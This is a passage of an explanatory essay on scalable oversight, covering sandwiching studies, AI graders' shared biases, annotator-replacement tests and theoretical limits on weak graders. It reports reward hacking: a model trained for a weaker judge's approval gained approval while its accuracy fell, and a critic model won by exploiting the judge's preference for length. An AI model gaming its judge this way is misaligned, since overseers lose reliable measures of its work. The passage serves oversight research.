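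Each part may also be sound when the whole is not, as in the machine translation dispute. A treatment plan can likewise contain five prescriptions that are each reasonable but dangerous together. Splitting is therefore better suited to work whose quality is mostly the sum of its parts, such as a set of calculations, than to a research strategy.

### Testing the aids by sandwiching

To test whether an aid works, researchers need to know when the judge is right. The usual design is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model has to be better at a task than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the model and the aid to do or judge the task without help from experts, who then score the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a model, and doctors would decide whether they had succeeded.

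*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. People could chat freely with an unreliable model before choosing one of four answers. One test used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

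| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with its best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The people and the model did better together than either did alone. But each test had only four participants after Bowman and colleagues excluded one unusually strong person from each. The participants also saw the right answer after every question.

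The results may also owe little to checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspected a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting the model's answer. Its expected score is easy to estimate. If people who scored 57.2% alone were guessing whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. Taking the model's direct answer to the remaining 57% of questions would give

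$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76,$$

almost exactly the score they achieved together. For the story questions the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual result. There, participants could ask for a quotation and look it up in the text, so checking may have helped.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with less room for that strategy. They gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly less than if they had accepted its direct answers. Showing them arguments for both answers first helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the questions online became more confident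 in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

A review of 106 earlier experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, similarly found that when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Experts assessing a model that has surpassed them would be in the same position.

Sandwiching cannot test that case directly, because nobody knows enough to score the top experts' judgments. Researchers can show that an aid helps medical students judge work that specialists understand, and then assume that it would help specialists judge work that nobody understands. A 2025 study by Engels and others gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In four games that simulate oversight, including debate, the supervisor succeeded less often as the system it supervised grew stronger.

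### AI graders and the mistakes they share

Many studies replace the human judge with an AI grader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common forms, in which the grader either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models, and 50 models make 1,225 pairs. Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the grader changes.

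AI graders tend to rate their own output above other models' work and to favour long answers and lists. Epoch AI has found that models sometimes rate their own output above better human work. Using a grader from a different developer, as the Harvard peer-review study did, reduces the risk of self-preference, but it doesn't remove biases that models from different companies share, including any they acquired through training that rewards appealing answers.

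Planted flaws test graders more directly. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between two designs for a machine learning experiment that differed by one deliberate flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the designs influenced their choices. The models favored designs that were detailed, open about procedure and conventional, even when the flaw lay in those features. Real proposals rarely come with an almost identical version without the flaw, so graders will probably do worse on them.

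Shared mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes/no questions by its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets those 80 right and five of the other 20. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20. Because there are only two possible answers, a model agrees with the grader wherever both are wrong, and the grader marks that answer correct. The grader therefore gives A 95 and B 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

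| | Truly right | Marked right by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens when each question has two possible answers and every model correctly answers all the questions the grader does. Real models miss some of those questions. Still, the ranking of the ten best models on a knowledge test changed substantially when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, graded them.

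### When a model may replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a rule for deciding whether an AI grader can replace human annotators. The rule requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, see whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people.
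3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the annotator, after giving it an allowance for being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The ten data sets ranged from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions, and on eight of them at least one of the six models passed. On the lesions, the models passed when judging colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

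The size of the allowance largely determines whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts, because experts' time is expensive. Given enough items, a model could then pass even if it matched the group at least as well as a certain expert on 70% of items, while the expert did at least as well as the model on 85%. Nearly every model failed on nearly every data set when the allowance was below 5 points, and nearly every model passed when it was above 30.

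A pass therefore means that a model is an acceptable substitute for the experts, not that it is better than them. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, the grader that does best on their test always reproduces the annotators' majority vote. A grader that correctly disagreed with the majority would score lower for doing so.

### Why a weaker grader saves at most half the labels

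A few true answers can correct a biased grader. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model's answer to question $i$ is truly right and 0 if not, and let $g_i$ be the grader's verdict in the same form. With $n$ questions whose true answers are known and $N$ others that only the grader has marked, a standard estimate of the model's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - g_i).$$

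The first part of the estimate is the grader's approval rate, and the second corrects the grader's average error. If the grader approves 82% of answers, and also approves 82% on the questions with known answers when 90% are actually right, the correction adds 8 percentage points and the estimate is 90%.

Verdicts from a cheap grader make the estimate more precise, and Dorner and colleagues worked out how much. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth, the $n$ true labels become worth at most

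$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many verdicts the grader adds. Now let $b$ be the model's true accuracy and $a$ the share of its answers on which the grader's verdict is correct. Their theorem says that

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \le a \le b \quad \Rightarrow \quad \rho^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A grader that is no more accurate than the model it judges can therefore at best halve the number of true labels needed.

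For example, suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the grader's verdict is correct 90% of the time on right and wrong answers alike. The grader will correctly reject 9% of all answers and wrongly reject another 9%. Half its rejections are false, so a rejection reveals little about the model. With the grader's verdicts, 1,000 true labels would be worth about 1,640 true labels alone.

The theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the questions given true labels are chosen at random, and that the estimate is correct on average whatever the grader's bias. Assuming the grader is equally biased towards every model would reduce the number of true labels needed, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction that works for one model may not work for another. Letting the grader give degrees of confidence does not raise the limit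 for this standard method. In tests on two benchmarks, the gain usually stayed below a factor of two even when the grader was somewhat better than the model.

The limit no longer holds when checking work is much easier than producing it. If the grader makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the possible gain rises to a factor of 20. The limit matters a great deal for work that people cannot easily check. For example, a hospital would need about 384 confirmed diagnoses to measure a model's accuracy to within three percentage points if the true figure is about 90%. With a grader no better than the model, it would still need at least 192. The same limit applies to human graders, including experts whom the model has surpassed. Such a grader can at most double the effective number of true labels, so it adds nothing when there are none.

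### Can each generation of judges train the next?

Optimists hope that judges can improve along with the models. People would help build a reliable judge, which would help train a better model, which would become the next judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using one generation of models to judge the next as a natural way for AI development to proceed.

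Researchers at Google DeepMind tested one step of this process. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it for approval from a weaker judge, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

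This is good evidence that a weaker judge can improve a stronger model, but the setup needed careful adjustment. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Word limits of 150 or less prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated points. The researchers could measure how reliable the judge was because every problem had a reference answer.

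An error that all the judges share would persist through every generation. Suppose the first generation gets 20% of questions wrong, 16% because of mistakes that its judge can detect and 4% because of a false belief that later models also learn. If each later generation halves the detectable mistakes, they fall to 1% of questions after four more generations. The true error rate is then 5%, and most of the remaining mistakes come from the false belief.

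A similar problem may already affect evaluations. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a test of code quality in which human experts scored only 15 of the 54 items. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so a grader that agreed with the "ground truth" was mostly agreeing with another model. The paper acknowledges this weakness and notes that earlier research found different model families erring in the same directions. Mixed panels, which did better than uniform ones in the debate experiments, are therefore only a partial defence.

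True labels at each generation work better, because even a few would expose the false belief. Researchers can get them for mathematics problems and biopsies, but seldom for a legal strategy or a ten-year research plan.
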